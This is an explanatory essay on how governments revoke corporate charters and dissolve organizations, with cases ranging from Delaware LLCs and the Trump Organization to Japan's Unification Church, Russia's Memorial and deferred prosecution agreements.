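A state that revokes a charter does not confiscate the corporation's property. The Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoint a receiver to wind up the corporation. The receiver collects what others owe it, sells its property, pays its creditors and gives the stockholders whatever remains. The corporation continues to exist for three years for this purpose, or longer if the court agrees. During that time it can sue and be sued but cannot carry on its business. A lawsuit begun within the three years continues until the parties have carried out the final judgment.

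Suppose a chemical company loses its charter when it has assets worth $30 million and ordinary debts of $50 million. Its creditors will receive 60 cents on the dollar, before the costs of winding up the company, and its stockholders will receive nothing. If the assets are worth $80 million instead, the creditors will receive full payment and the stockholders will share $30 million. The owners of a solvent company can therefore keep a good deal of money after a revocation, unless the state also fines the company or its victims win damages.

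Delaware makes some provision for victims who do not yet know they have a claim. A dissolved company can follow a formal notice procedure, in which the court decides how much to set aside for claims likely to emerge within five years, or within ten at most. Stockholders may later have to give back up to the amount they received, but after the formal procedure only in suits begun within the three years. If the chemical company's waste causes cancers twenty years later, the victims may find no money and nobody to sue. A state that wants compensation for slow-moving harm therefore has a reason to keep the company alive.

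The receiver can sell the factory as a going concern instead of closing it, and the buyer can keep the same managers and run it as before under a different charter. Revocation ends the corporation's legal existence, but the harmful activity may continue unless the court attaches conditions to the sale or a regulator intervenes.

### Campaigns and suits since 1998

In 1998 New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, sued to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, two nonprofit corporations that were chartered in New York, funded by cigarette companies and still operating. He accused them of misleading the public about smoking while presenting themselves as sources of honest research and information. The council agreed to a plan of dissolution. That November the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states and agreed that both organizations would close. The manufacturers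 kept their own charters, and the settlement let them form new trade associations under certain restrictions.

In September 1998 a coalition of campaign groups asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to revoke the charter of Union Oil Company of California, the main operating company of the oil producer Unocal. They cited its pollution record and its part in a pipeline project in Burma, where they accused it of complicity in forced labor. Lungren rejected the petition within days, and the company was still in business when Chevron bought its parent in 2005. California law lets private parties complain but gives them no obvious way to make the attorney general act.

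Massey Energy was also operating when campaigners asked Delaware to revoke its charter in 2010, after the West Virginia mine explosion. The attorney general, Beau Biden, did not sue. The following year another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, bought Massey and its mines in an ordinary sale.

Delaware acted against Backpage, a classified advertising website that the authorities accused of promoting prostitution and child sex trafficking. Federal agents seized the site in April 2018, but the company behind it remained in good standing on Delaware's register, according to Delaware Public Media. This was partly because Backpage was a limited liability company (LLC), and Delaware's attorney general had no statutory power to ask a court to cancel an LLC until July 2018. An LLC is a form of business with looser internal rules than a corporation. *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation;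 proceedings* (2021), a section of the Delaware Code, now lets the attorney general seek cancellation for "abuse or misuse" of an LLC's powers, privileges or existence.

The attorney general sued in November 2018, and the court entered an agreed judgment against four Backpage companies in June 2019. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) describes the case as the first use of the power against LLCs. Revocation did almost nothing to stop Backpage, because the seizure of its website had already shut it down. Before the judgment, Backpage had also pleaded guilty to crimes and agreed to forfeit its assets to the federal government. Federal prosecutors asked Delaware to wait, so the judgment delayed the cancellations until 31 days after the end of the criminal cases.

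Delaware's later suits mostly concerned shell companies, which hold money or assets but run no real business. In September 2019 the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, filed six complaints asking the court to dissolve 15 companies, according to *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019). Six belonged to Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Manafort's associate Richard Gates. Two belonged to Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer. Most of the others had links to drug trafficking or the illegal sale of medicines. One of the 15, Masters International, had stayed on the register for ten years after the U.S. government sanctioned it in February 2009 for undermining democracy in Zimbabwe.

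Delaware News (2020) reported the end of Cohen's two companies in October 2020. Later that month the state won a default judgment against six Manafort and Gates companies, whose owners had not replied in more than 13 months. Three of the six were already legally defunct, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020). One had been void since 2014 for failing to pay taxes and file reports. A judgment against such a company still has some use, because owners can often revive the company by paying the overdue taxes. But these cases tested the power against defendants that had no employees to protect and did not contest the cases.

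### The Trump Organization

New York tried a much harsher remedy against a large operating business, Donald Trump's property group, the Trump Organization. Attorney General Letitia James sued in 2022 under Executive Law section 63(12), a 1956 statute against repeated fraud or illegality in business. She alleged that Trump had overstated his wealth by as much as $2.2 billion a year in statements to banks and insurers.

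On September 26, 2023, Justice Arthur Engoron found the defendants liable and cancelled their business certificates. Just Security's *Defendants notice of appeal of order granting partial summary judgment* (2023) shows that the order also covered companies outside the case that the individual defendants controlled or beneficially owned. Engoron also told both sides to suggest receivers to manage the "dissolution".

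It was unclear what cancelling the certificates would mean. Companies file them under section 130 of New York's General Business Law to trade under an assumed name, and a company can lose one without losing its charter. When lawyers asked whether the receivers would sell the buildings, Engoron promised to clarify later. Condon (2024), in *If Trump's real estate empire is 'dissolved' under New York anti-fraud law*, reported that legal experts thought Trump might, at worst, lose Trump Tower and golf clubs in Florida and Scotland. James had not asked for any of this, and one of the state's lawyers told the court that the state did not want anything that would cause the business to be liquidated.

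An appeals judge suspended the cancellation on October 6, according to Legal Dive. After a trial, Engoron withdrew the cancellation in February 2024 as no longer necessary and left any dissolution to case-by-case review by a court-appointed compliance director. He instead ordered the defendants to pay about $464 million, including interest, and barred Trump from serving as an officer or director of a New York company for three years.

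The appeals court threw out the whole payment in *People v Trump* (2025) but upheld the finding of liability and the restrictions on the business. Two of the five judges thought that Engoron was right about liability but that the payment was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. Two others wanted a new trial on some of the transactions and joined the order only so that the case could go to New York's highest court. The fifth would have dismissed the case. The judges did not rule on the cancellation, which was no longer in dispute, so the case offers little guidance on whether a court may close a large company in this way.

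*17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the appeal was still pending in November 2026. Trump's lawyers argue that no lender or insurer ever complained and that the company paid them all in full. The 17 attorneys general reply that many states let officials act against fraud without a complaint from anyone who was deceived. Trump's argument is a poor reason to tolerate the false statements, since a lender may have its own reasons to stay silent, but it is a better reason not to dissolve the company, because officials usually close a fraudulent business to protect future victims.

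### How often courts close a business

The Associated Press, for which Condon was writing, searched two legal databases for cases under the 1956 statute. It found nearly 150, and courts had closed the business in about a dozen of them. That is roughly 8%, or one closure every five or six years. The true number may be higher, because some cases ended in settlements that the databases do not record.

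In almost every closure, customers or investors had lost money, and judges usually acted to stop an ongoing fraud. One business, a private equity firm, stole millions of dollars from thousands of investors. The only business without obvious victims was a small company that wrote term papers for college students. A court closed it in 1972.

Judges sometimes refused to close businesses that had done serious harm. In 2011 a judge refused to shut a river rafting company after a customer drowned, even though the state had shown that the company repeatedly used unlicensed guides or none at all. The judge ordered the owner to post a $50,000 bond and improve the business. In 2001 another judge declined to put a pornography website into receivership over millions of dollars in illegal credit card charges, calling a receiver an "extraordinary remedy". Prosecutors later said that the Gambino crime family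 had been running the site.

These figures come from one state and one fraud statute, so they can't give a national rate of charter revocation. But the New York statute requires no proof that the business intended to deceive or that anyone lost money, which makes it easier to use than a law that requires serious abuse of a charter. If courts rarely close a business even under that statute, they probably revoke charters for misconduct even less often. Most companies that disappear from a state's register are dissolved administratively, meaning an official removes them without trial, usually over unpaid fees or missing filings. Counting them would make revocation for misconduct look more common than it is.

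### Why officials hold back

Revoking a charter would often do the most harm to people who did nothing wrong. If a court closes a mining company, the miners may lose their jobs, and suppliers may recover only part of what the company owes them. The executives who ignored the safety rules can look for work elsewhere, unless the state also proceeds against them personally. A sale to a new owner would protect many of the jobs, but an attorney general cannot promise a buyer. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following its 2002 conviction, officials could easily imagine such losses.

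Officials usually have milder remedies that are easier to defend in court. They can seek a fine, an injunction or an outside monitor, which allow the company to keep earning money to compensate its victims. James proposed that a monitor oversee the Trump Organization for five years before the court decided whether to revoke its certificates. The threat of revocation may change a company's behavior more than immediate closure would, because the company still has something to lose, but it works only if the managers believe the state would carry it out.

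A contested case is also expensive. James's office began investigating the Trump Organization in March 2020, reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 65 witnesses. The trial lasted 11 weeks, and appeals were still going on nearly three years after it ended. Delaware could close Manafort's companies cheaply because nobody defended them, but a company the size of Unocal would have fought for years. An attorney general with a limited budget can bring many consumer cases for the price of one such suit.

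Delaware has a financial reason for restraint as well, since it earns a large share of its revenue from company taxes and fees. If it revoked the charter of a major corporation, others might incorporate elsewhere. The same interest can favor action against shell companies, because Delaware benefits from keeping money launderers off the register that its paying companies use. Jennings called the Manafort judgment a victory for "the integrity of Delaware's corporate brand". These incentives fit the pattern of Delaware's recent cases but do not prove that money explains it, since the shells were also much easier to defeat in court.

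### The case for wider use

Advocates of revoking charters more often argue that fines do not deter large corporations. Ramirez, a former federal prosecutor, points out in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2005) that a corporation cannot go to prison or feel shame, and that its managers decide by comparing costs and benefits. If a safety repair costs $100 million and the expected penalties are $50 million, the company saves money by breaking the law. Ramirez compares revocation to the "three strikes" laws that impose long sentences on repeat offenders, and suggests that the state may need to "kill" a few corporations to deter the rest.

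This argument is right that a penalty has to exceed what the offense earns, but a large enough fine would also do that. A fine larger than the company's entire value would leave shareholders with less than a revocation that paid them whatever remained. Revocation differs more from a fine when the problem lies in the organization itself, for example when a company has kept breaking the law under several sets of managers despite repeated fines. Breaking up such a company and selling the parts to different owners might stop the lawbreaking when fines had not.

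Deterrence also depends on how likely the punishment is. Managers who know that courts almost never close a large company will discount the threat, however severe. Advocates can answer that the state should therefore revoke charters more often. But the first few revocations would impose heavy losses on employees and small investors for a deterrent effect that nobody has yet measured.

Free Speech For People (2015), the advocacy group that had petitioned Delaware over Massey, proposes a Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act. It would let citizens and shareholders bring a revocation suit without the attorney general if they alleged three different corporate felonies within ten years. The court's powers and procedures would not change. The proposal responds to the Unocal and Massey petitions, which failed because one official in each state declined to sue and no judge ever considered the evidence.

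Critics can reply that private plaintiffs may have selfish motives. A competitor could buy a few shares and sue to damage a rival, or a law firm could threaten a suit to obtain a settlement. The requirement of three felonies would screen out most companies, but the group's summary refers to plaintiffs alleging the felonies at the outset, not proving them. A legislature could meet much of this objection by requiring convictions, but that would exclude companies that avoided conviction by settling with prosecutors. Those may include some of the large repeat offenders that advocates most want to reach.

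Judges could also still refuse to revoke a charter. The rafting company and the pornography website both kept operating after the attorney general asked a court to take them over, so giving more people the right to sue might produce more trials without many more revocations. California's statute may offer a more practical route because it lets a court order "partial relief" in a revocation suit. For example, a judge unwilling to dissolve an oil company might order it to sell a dangerous refinery.

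## Dissolving charities, fraudulent companies and religious bodies

Courts rarely revoke the charter of a working business, but states routinely end the legal existence of other organizations. Most are companies that have stopped filing paperwork, small frauds, or charities whose founders kept the money. The largest recent exception is the Unification Church, which lost its legal status in Japan in March 2026, when it still had about 280 churches there.

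### Removal from the register

Administrative dissolution needs no trial. In Britain, the registrar at Companies House, the agency that keeps the company register, handles it. Four quarterly releases, ending with Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026), record a total of about 787,000 dissolutions in a year, or one for every seven companies on the register. That total includes companies that asked to close. In the following quarter, the registrar struck off 67,815 companies compulsorily, while 80,643 closed voluntarily and 8,057 closed after liquidation, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026).

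The registrar can begin striking a company off the register when it has no directors, or when it fails to file its accounts or the yearly statement confirming its registered details. Under the Companies Act 2006, the registrar first writes to ask whether the company is still in business. If the company does not answer two letters, the registrar publishes a notice in the Gazette, an official journal, and can strike the company off two months later. An unpaid supplier or anyone else with an interest can object. After a final notice, the company no longer exists, and anything it still owns passes to the Crown.

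Many companies seem to respond in time. In the same quarter, the registrar published first notices of compulsory strike-off against 126,219 companies, nearly twice as many as it struck off. The two figures cover different companies, and an outage in June delayed some removals, so they do not show exactly what share of companies avoided being struck off.

A former director or shareholder can have a company restored to the register without going to court if it was still trading when the registrar struck it off. They have six years to apply, and must file the missing documents and pay the fees and penalties. The law then treats the company as if it had never stopped existing. Creditors have to apply to a court, as do the owners of a company that closed voluntarily. During the quarter, 1,642 companies were restored, about one for every 95 that the registrar struck off. Presumably most owners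 had no further use for the company, or found it cheaper to form another.

Administrative dissolution does little to check harmful organizations, because it penalizes companies for failing to file required documents. A company that poisons a river but files its accounts on time will stay on the register. Removal can even help a dishonest owner, since creditors who miss the Gazette notice must have the company restored before they can sue it.

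### Winding up companies in the public interest

Britain has a separate procedure for companies that harm the public. Section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a government minister petition a court to wind up a company when this seems "expedient in the public interest", even if the company is solvent and has not been convicted of a crime. The judge then decides whether winding it up would be "just and equitable".

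A case usually begins with a confidential investigation by the Insolvency Service, the agency that handles these petitions for the minister. Its investigators can demand documents and explanations from a company that is still trading. If they find, for example, that a firm is selling worthless investments to pensioners, the agency can petition for a winding-up order. If the money is likely to disappear, the agency can also ask the judge to appoint a provisional liquidator to take control of the firm's accounts and records before the full hearing. If the judge later makes the order, a public official called the official receiver normally takes over, sells what the firm owns and pays its creditors.

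Judges do not have to accept the minister's opinion. In *Re Walter L Jacob* (1989), a case about a share dealer, the Court of Appeal told them to weigh the reasons for and against winding up. The government later petitioned to wind up the British arm of Amway, which sells household goods through a network of independent sellers, arguing that sellers had attracted recruits with exaggerated accounts of what they could earn. Amway changed its rules before the trial. In 2008 the judge weighed the reasons on both sides, accepted the company's undertakings and refused to close it. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

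The Insolvency Service (2026) obtained 52 of these winding-up orders in the year to March 2026, with none in June or December and 12 in January. It concluded 185 investigations of live companies in the same year, so perhaps a quarter of investigations end in a winding-up. This is a rough estimate because some of the orders will have come from investigations that finished earlier. If the spring of 2026 was typical, the registrar compulsorily strikes off about 5,000 companies for each one that a court winds up in this way.

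Even so, British judges closed about four times as many companies in one year as the Associated Press found had been closed under New York's fraud statute since 1956. Britain's specialized agency, which can investigate in private and freeze a company's money early, probably explains some of the difference. The totals do not show how large the companies were. Amway's case suggests that an established company has a good chance of surviving because, unlike a firm that sells only worthless investments, it has a lawful business worth keeping and can credibly promise to reform.

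### Charities

American attorneys general have a stronger position against charities than against businesses because the law makes them guardians of donated money. A charity also has no shareholders to lose an investment. When it dissolves, its remaining assets generally go to another charity with a similar purpose, so the founders cannot collect a surplus as the stockholders of a solvent business can.

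On October 7, 2026, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed an agreement in court to dissolve Auto Tech Donations, a nonprofit that accepted donated vehicles. *Attorney General Ellison dissolves vehicle donation nonprofit for noncompliance* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's president, Prince Singh, had resold vehicles for personal benefit. The nonprofit had no functioning board and kept inadequate records. Singh must repay the donors and may never again found a nonprofit or serve as a director or officer of one.

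The *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2026) from NASCO, the association of state charity officials, describes similar cases elsewhere. In January 2026, officials in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia shut down two youth clubs whose organizers had sent children door to door to sell candy. The organizers told buyers the money would pay for scholarships, but kept it. Oregon is suing to dissolve a disaster relief group after finding that its leader diverted nearly $837,000. The report covers only a sample of cases, so it gives no national total.

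New York Attorney General Letitia James sued in August 2026 to dissolve Healing for Heroes, a charity that promised outdoor retreats for disabled veterans. According to the Post-Journal's *Shut Down Sought* (2026), the state alleges that it held four retreats, all for board members and their friends and families. The couple who ran it allegedly rented out the charity's property on Airbnb at least 32 times and kept more than $33,000.

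Dissolution may be the least important part of these cases. Once the founder has left and the money is spent, little remains of the nonprofit except its name, and registering a new one is easy. Banning the founder does more to prevent a repeat. In the largest scheme that NASCO describes, a vehicle donation business called Kars R Us raised more than $45 million for a breast cancer charity, and only 0.28% of it paid for screenings. Nineteen states and the Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent fundraising ban on the company's former president and strict conditions on its future fundraising, but NASCO does not mention a dissolution.

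### The National Rifle Association

James had earlier tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a nonprofit gun rights group with millions of members that has held a New York charter since 1871. In 2020 she sued it and four current or former executives, including its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, alleging that they had spent its money on private flights, holidays and favors for associates. New York law lets the attorney general seek dissolution when a nonprofit persistently acts fraudulently or illegally, or when the people in control have looted it.

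Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022, before any trial. He thought the allegations, if true, amounted to a grim story of greed and poor oversight. But in his view the main victims were the NRA itself and its members and donors, and James had not alleged the kind of public harm that would justify ending the organization. She had not alleged that the NRA was a sham or that it could no longer do lawful work for its members. Cohen pointed out that the court could remove the executives and make them repay the money. He also feared dissolution would intrude on the members' freedom of speech and assembly.

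This reasoning protects the NRA's millions of members, who had done nothing wrong and were themselves victims of the alleged looting. Dissolution would also have taken their organization from them. One could still object that the reasoning favors large organizations, since the NRA's executives could point to those members, whereas Healing for Heroes is easy to dissolve because, on the state's account, it served only its insiders. The NRA kept its charter, but the narrower remedies had some effect. In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had cost the NRA $5.4 million, and Cohen later barred him from holding a paid position there for ten years.

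### Japan and the Unification Church

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in South Korea in 1954. Its Japanese branch became a religious corporation in 1964 and now calls itself the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification. According to the Tokyo High Court, Japanese courts from 1994 onward ordered the branch to compensate people whom its followers had wrongfully induced to donate or buy goods. Several followers also received criminal penalties for intimidating customers into buying personal seals and ornaments. In 2009 the church told its local leaders not to press for donations by invoking the fate of people's ancestors, and not to take more than believers could afford.

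The government sought dissolution only after a gunman killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. The suspect reportedly blamed the church for bankrupting his mother, who had donated at least 100 million yen, and believed Abe was close to it. The education ministry, which supervises large religious corporations, then demanded information from the church seven times. The church left some questions unanswered, and the ministry petitioned for its dissolution on October 13, 2023. In March 2024 a court fined the church's president over the missing answers.

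Japanese law allows a court to dissolve a religious corporation that has broken the law and clearly done serious harm to public welfare. Before the Unification Church case, courts had used this ground only after crimes by a group's leaders, most famously against Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Unification Church argued that torts, which are civil wrongs that courts remedy with damages, did not count as breaking the law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in March 2025, in a case over a fine imposed on the church's president.

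Later that month the Tokyo District Court ordered the church to dissolve. It found the harm extensive and continuous and did not expect the church to reform voluntarily, according to Religion News Service's *Court in Japan orders the dissolution of the Unification Church* (2025). The High Court upheld the order on March 4, 2026, and it took effect at once, although the church could still appeal. On June 22 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the final appeal. This was the first time the Supreme Court had finalized such an order on the basis of torts, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*.

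The liquidator, lawyer Hisashi Ito, took control on the day of the High Court's decision. By April he had secured at least 40 billion yen in deposits and planned to sell about 200 properties, according to Jiji Press' *Unification Church Liquidator Begins Accepting Victim Claims* (2026). Former followers, their families and their heirs have until May 20, 2027, to claim compensation. Without the dissolution, each would have had to sue the church or negotiate with it.

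Only 411 people had filed claims by late November, according to the liquidator's *Seventh Report* (Ito, 2026), although Ito had spent about 450 million yen on newspaper and television advertising. Because the church's donation records are incomplete and many claimants have lost their own, about 400 lawyers are helping to interview every claimant in person. Ito has ended more than 90% of the church's leases and will dismiss all but a few of the remaining 30 or so employees on December 10. Selling the buildings has been difficult. Some electricity suppliers refused to renew their contracts, and the government had to ask banks not to reject buyers' loan applications merely because the church was the seller.

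Jiji Press' *Unification Church Believers Eye New Organization for Continuation* (2026) reports that about 100,000 Unification Church believers lost the use of their churches and had to worship at home or online. The Supreme Court of Japan (2026) reasoned that dissolution removes a body's legal personality but has no legal effect on what believers may do. Duval (2026), in *Hundreds of Thousands of Unification Church Believers Deprived of Places of Worship*, counters that liquidators had already closed 260 places of worship. Both accounts are correct. Believers may still pray together, but dissolution closed their places of worship because the corporation owned or rented the buildings.

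In April, former executives reportedly set up a successor with the same name, led by Masaichi Hori, a former head of the Japanese church (Hernon, 2026, *Dissolved But Not Gone*). In August, Kim (2026, *Donation Controversy Again Despite Dissolution of Japan's Unification Church*) reported that the movement was still guiding believers on donations. Dissolution took the church's money, buildings and staff and gave victims one place to file claims, but it left the leaders free to regroup and ask the same people for money. Japan's December 2022 statute against abusive solicitation may restrain them more from now on, because it also covers groups without legal personality.

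### Political abuse

Governments can use the same power against their critics. Soviet dissidents founded Memorial in the late 1980s to document the victims of Stalin's terror. In November 2021 Russian prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to liquidate International Memorial, the group's central body. They cited its repeated failure to label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent", a status that Russia imposes on groups that receive foreign money and engage in loosely defined political activity. Memorial had already paid fines for the missing labels.

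The court ordered the liquidation on December 28. During the hearing, a prosecutor complained that Memorial portrayed the Soviet Union as a terrorist state, a complaint unrelated to labels. The next day, a Moscow court ordered Memorial's human rights center to close. Both appealed and lost in 2022. Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

Russia followed most of the procedures meant to protect an organization. Prosecutors relied on a published statute, and Memorial had lawyers, a hearing and an appeal. Requiring a court order is therefore a weak safeguard if judges will not rule against the government. The problem also arises outside authoritarian states. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization chartered in New York, because it had not registered to do business in the state.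 The NAACP could not operate in Alabama for eight years.

### Constitutional limits

Defenders of the power reply that constitutions can confine it to serious cases. In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court ended Alabama's exclusion of the NAACP. It held that the case concerned people's freedom to associate to advocate ideas, and that the state could not defeat this freedom by treating the dispute as one about a corporation's permission to do business. An attorney general who wants to dissolve an advocacy group today must overcome that precedent. James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for office, and the group's supporters saw her lawsuit as retaliation. Cohen's ruling protected the NRA's members without deciding whether the lawsuit was retaliatory.

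European human rights law also requires penalties to be proportionate. In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated freedom of religion and association by dissolving a religious community. One reason was that Russian law offered no milder penalty, such as a warning or a fine. In June 2022 the same court ruled against the foreign agent law in a case that Memorial had helped to bring. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, and it refused to comply.

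The same standard leaves room for disagreement when applied to Japan. Introvigne (2026), in *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, argues that the judges reinterpreted the law under political pressure and gave thin reasons. The timing supports part of this complaint, since courts had been awarding damages against the church for 28 years before Abe's death moved the government to act. Counting torts as violations of the law also makes dissolution easier to justify, because almost any large organization will eventually lose a civil suit. But the law separately requires serious harm to public welfare. Unlike the Russian prosecutors in the Memorial case, the ministry could cite decades of judgments in favor of identifiable victims, and the church had already had a chance to reform after issuing its own instructions in 2009.

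A legislature can write some of this protection into the statute, for example by requiring proof of serious harm to particular people and proof that milder remedies have failed. Such a test would make it harder to use a labeling offense as grounds for dissolution. It would also slow action against a dangerous organization, and its effect would still depend on the judges. Delaware's law contains no such test, so a Delaware corporation has to rely on the courts and the Constitution for protection against a hostile official.

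## Prosecution, licences and negotiated conditions

A government can discipline a corporation without revoking its charter. It can prosecute the company, withdraw a licence that the business needs, or use the threat of either to negotiate changes. Most companies survive this, but some fail because they cannot operate without a licence or their customers' trust.

Under U.S. federal law, a corporation is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors can therefore convict a company whose salesman bribed a foreign official, even if nobody senior approved the bribe. A court can fine the company, order it to compensate victims and put it on probation while it reforms. Other laws can add bans that a hospital chain or a weapons manufacturer may fear far more than the fine. A company convicted of defrauding Medicare, the public health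 insurance program for older Americans, cannot sell to federal health programs for at least five years. Federal agencies can also refuse new contracts to a company convicted of fraud.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and the auditor of Enron, an energy trading company that collapsed in late 2001. In October 2001, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen employees shredded documents and deleted emails about Enron. In March 2002, federal prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstruction of justice.

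Andersen's clients began leaving in large numbers before the trial. Companies pay for an audit so that investors will trust their accounts, and an auditor accused of destroying evidence can't offer much reassurance. Samuel Buell, one of the trial prosecutors, later wrote that this dependence on reputation put the big audit firms "exceptionally at risk", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. A Houston jury convicted Andersen in June. SEC rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, and the firm agreed to stop those audits by the end of August.

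The court fined Andersen $500,000 and sentenced it to five years' probation. In *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, Ainslie puts the job losses in the United States at about 28,000. Fewer than 3,000 employees remained at the end of August, mostly to collect unpaid bills, cancel leases and defend lawsuits. Andersen was a partnership, so it had no corporate charter to revoke.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005. Prosecutors had needed to prove that the firm "corruptly" persuaded its employees to destroy documents, but the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The judge also had not required jurors to link the shredding to any particular official proceeding. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, and the government could have tried it again. The government chose not to, and by then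 the firm had no audit practice to resume.

Andersen was already in trouble when it was indicted, though lawyers often cite it as proof that an indictment can kill a company. It had settled with the SEC in the summer of 2001 over its audits of Waste Management, a garbage company, and Enron's investors were suing it for enormous sums. It might have failed even without the criminal charge. Many of its employees and clients moved to the four remaining large accounting firms, so the number of jobs lost at Andersen overstates how many people were out of work for long.

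### What happened to other convicted companies

Prosecutors became wary of charging large companies after Andersen's collapse, although nobody had checked what usually happens to a company after a conviction. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) used a public database of convicted organizations to identify 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and traced what became of each.

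According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of the 51 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange. Another 11 had merged with other companies or accepted takeovers on favorable terms. Only four had failed, and Markoff concluded that none of them failed because of its conviction. Andersen was not in the sample because it had no publicly traded shares.

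The study is good evidence against the belief that any conviction is likely to destroy a public company, but much weaker evidence about the companies that prosecutors chose not to convict. Suppose conviction would destroy 10 of every 100 offending companies, and prosecutors can usually tell which ones. If they settle with those ten and convict some of the others, a researcher who studies the convicted companies will find that all of them survived. Prosecutors can also charge a subsidiary to protect its parent. In 2009 a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer pleaded guilty to illegally promoting a painkiller, while Pfizer avoided a conviction that might have ended its sales to federal health programs.

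The sample is also too small to rule out a modest risk. If conviction destroyed one company in thirty, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing no such failures in a sample of 51. Prosecutors might reasonably take that risk with a small company but not with one that employs 100,000 people.

Markoff's recommendation partly allows for this problem. Prosecutors would settle only when a conviction threatened the company's core business, as it did at Andersen. A defender of current practice could accept that test but argue that it covers more companies than Markoff thinks, since banks, drug companies and military contractors all depend on government permission or government customers.

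### Deferred prosecution agreements

Most of these settlements are deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors file a criminal charge but agree to postpone the case, often for about three years. In return, the company admits the facts, pays a penalty, cooperates against its employees and promises to improve its controls, sometimes under an outside monitor. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps its promises, but can go to trial with its admissions as evidence if it breaks them. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors do not file a charge.

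Judges have little say in deferred prosecution agreements. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a judge may not reject one for being too lenient. Prosecutors write the terms and normally decide whether the company has broken them.

Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that the system deters little because it is "more carrots than sticks". If a bribery scheme would earn $30 million and the company has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $150 million for the scheme to lose money on average. Yet fines on public corporations between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value, or $20 million for a company worth $50 billion. Adding repayments to victims and surrendered profits raises the average to 0.09%. In nearly half of 255 criminal cases from the same years, the company paid no criminal fine.

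These averages leave out most civil penalties and private lawsuits, which Coffee thinks usually cost companies more than criminal fines, and they don't show how much companies earned from each crime. Coffee's point that share prices rarely fall when the government announces a record penalty is weaker still, as Coffee partly acknowledges. Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day of its $5 billion privacy penalty in 2019, but investors had known for months that a large penalty was coming. Share prices often fall earlier, when news of the misconduct first breaks.

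Some economists defend leniency because the government depends on companies to find their own crimes. If reporting a bribe could ruin the company, its managers have a reason not to look for bribes. Coffee replies that companies rarely report themselves even under the current lenient rules, and that prosecutors give credit for compliance programs that have already failed. Coffee would reserve leniency for companies that report crimes and identify the employees responsible.

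Another defense of deferred prosecution is that prosecutors can use an agreement to reform a company, whereas a fine only takes its money. Markoff found this a poor reason to avoid a conviction, because many of the convicted companies had accepted compliance programs in their guilty pleas. The best remaining argument is that deferred prosecution protects employees and customers when the company would lose its license if convicted.

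Coffee has also proposed an "equity fine", in which the company would issue new shares to the state or to a fund for victims. This would hurt shareholders without taking cash the company needs for wages or repairs. If a company with 90 million shares had to issue 10 million more, the existing shareholders' stake would fall from 100% to 90%. The fine could therefore be very large without making the company insolvent, though investors who had nothing to do with the crime would still pay for it.

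Boeing's case suggests that prosecutors find it hard to carry out their threat to prosecute a company that breaks its agreement. In January 2021 Boeing admitted deceiving the federal aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion under a three-year agreement. Two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and the Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The department then offered a new agreement not to prosecute. The judge disagreed with that decision but dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to block it.

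### Convicted banks and their charters

States usually charter corporations, but a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, charters national banks. Under a 1992 statute, if a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the U.S. attorney general must notify the Comptroller. The Comptroller must then give notice that they intend to terminate the bank's charter and schedule a hearing. For lesser offenses, such as failing to report large cash transactions, the Comptroller can decide whether to begin this process.

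The statute requires the Comptroller to hold a hearing but not to close the bank. The Comptroller must consider whether senior managers knew of the crime, whether the bank had policies to prevent it, how fully the bank cooperated, what it has since improved, and whether closing it would leave the local community without adequate banking.

This procedure appears never to have closed a bank. Prosecutors choose the charge, so they can avoid triggering it. In 2012 HSBC admitted that weak controls at its American bank had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid about $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement and was not convicted. House committee staff later reported that senior Justice Department officials had rejected a recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system.

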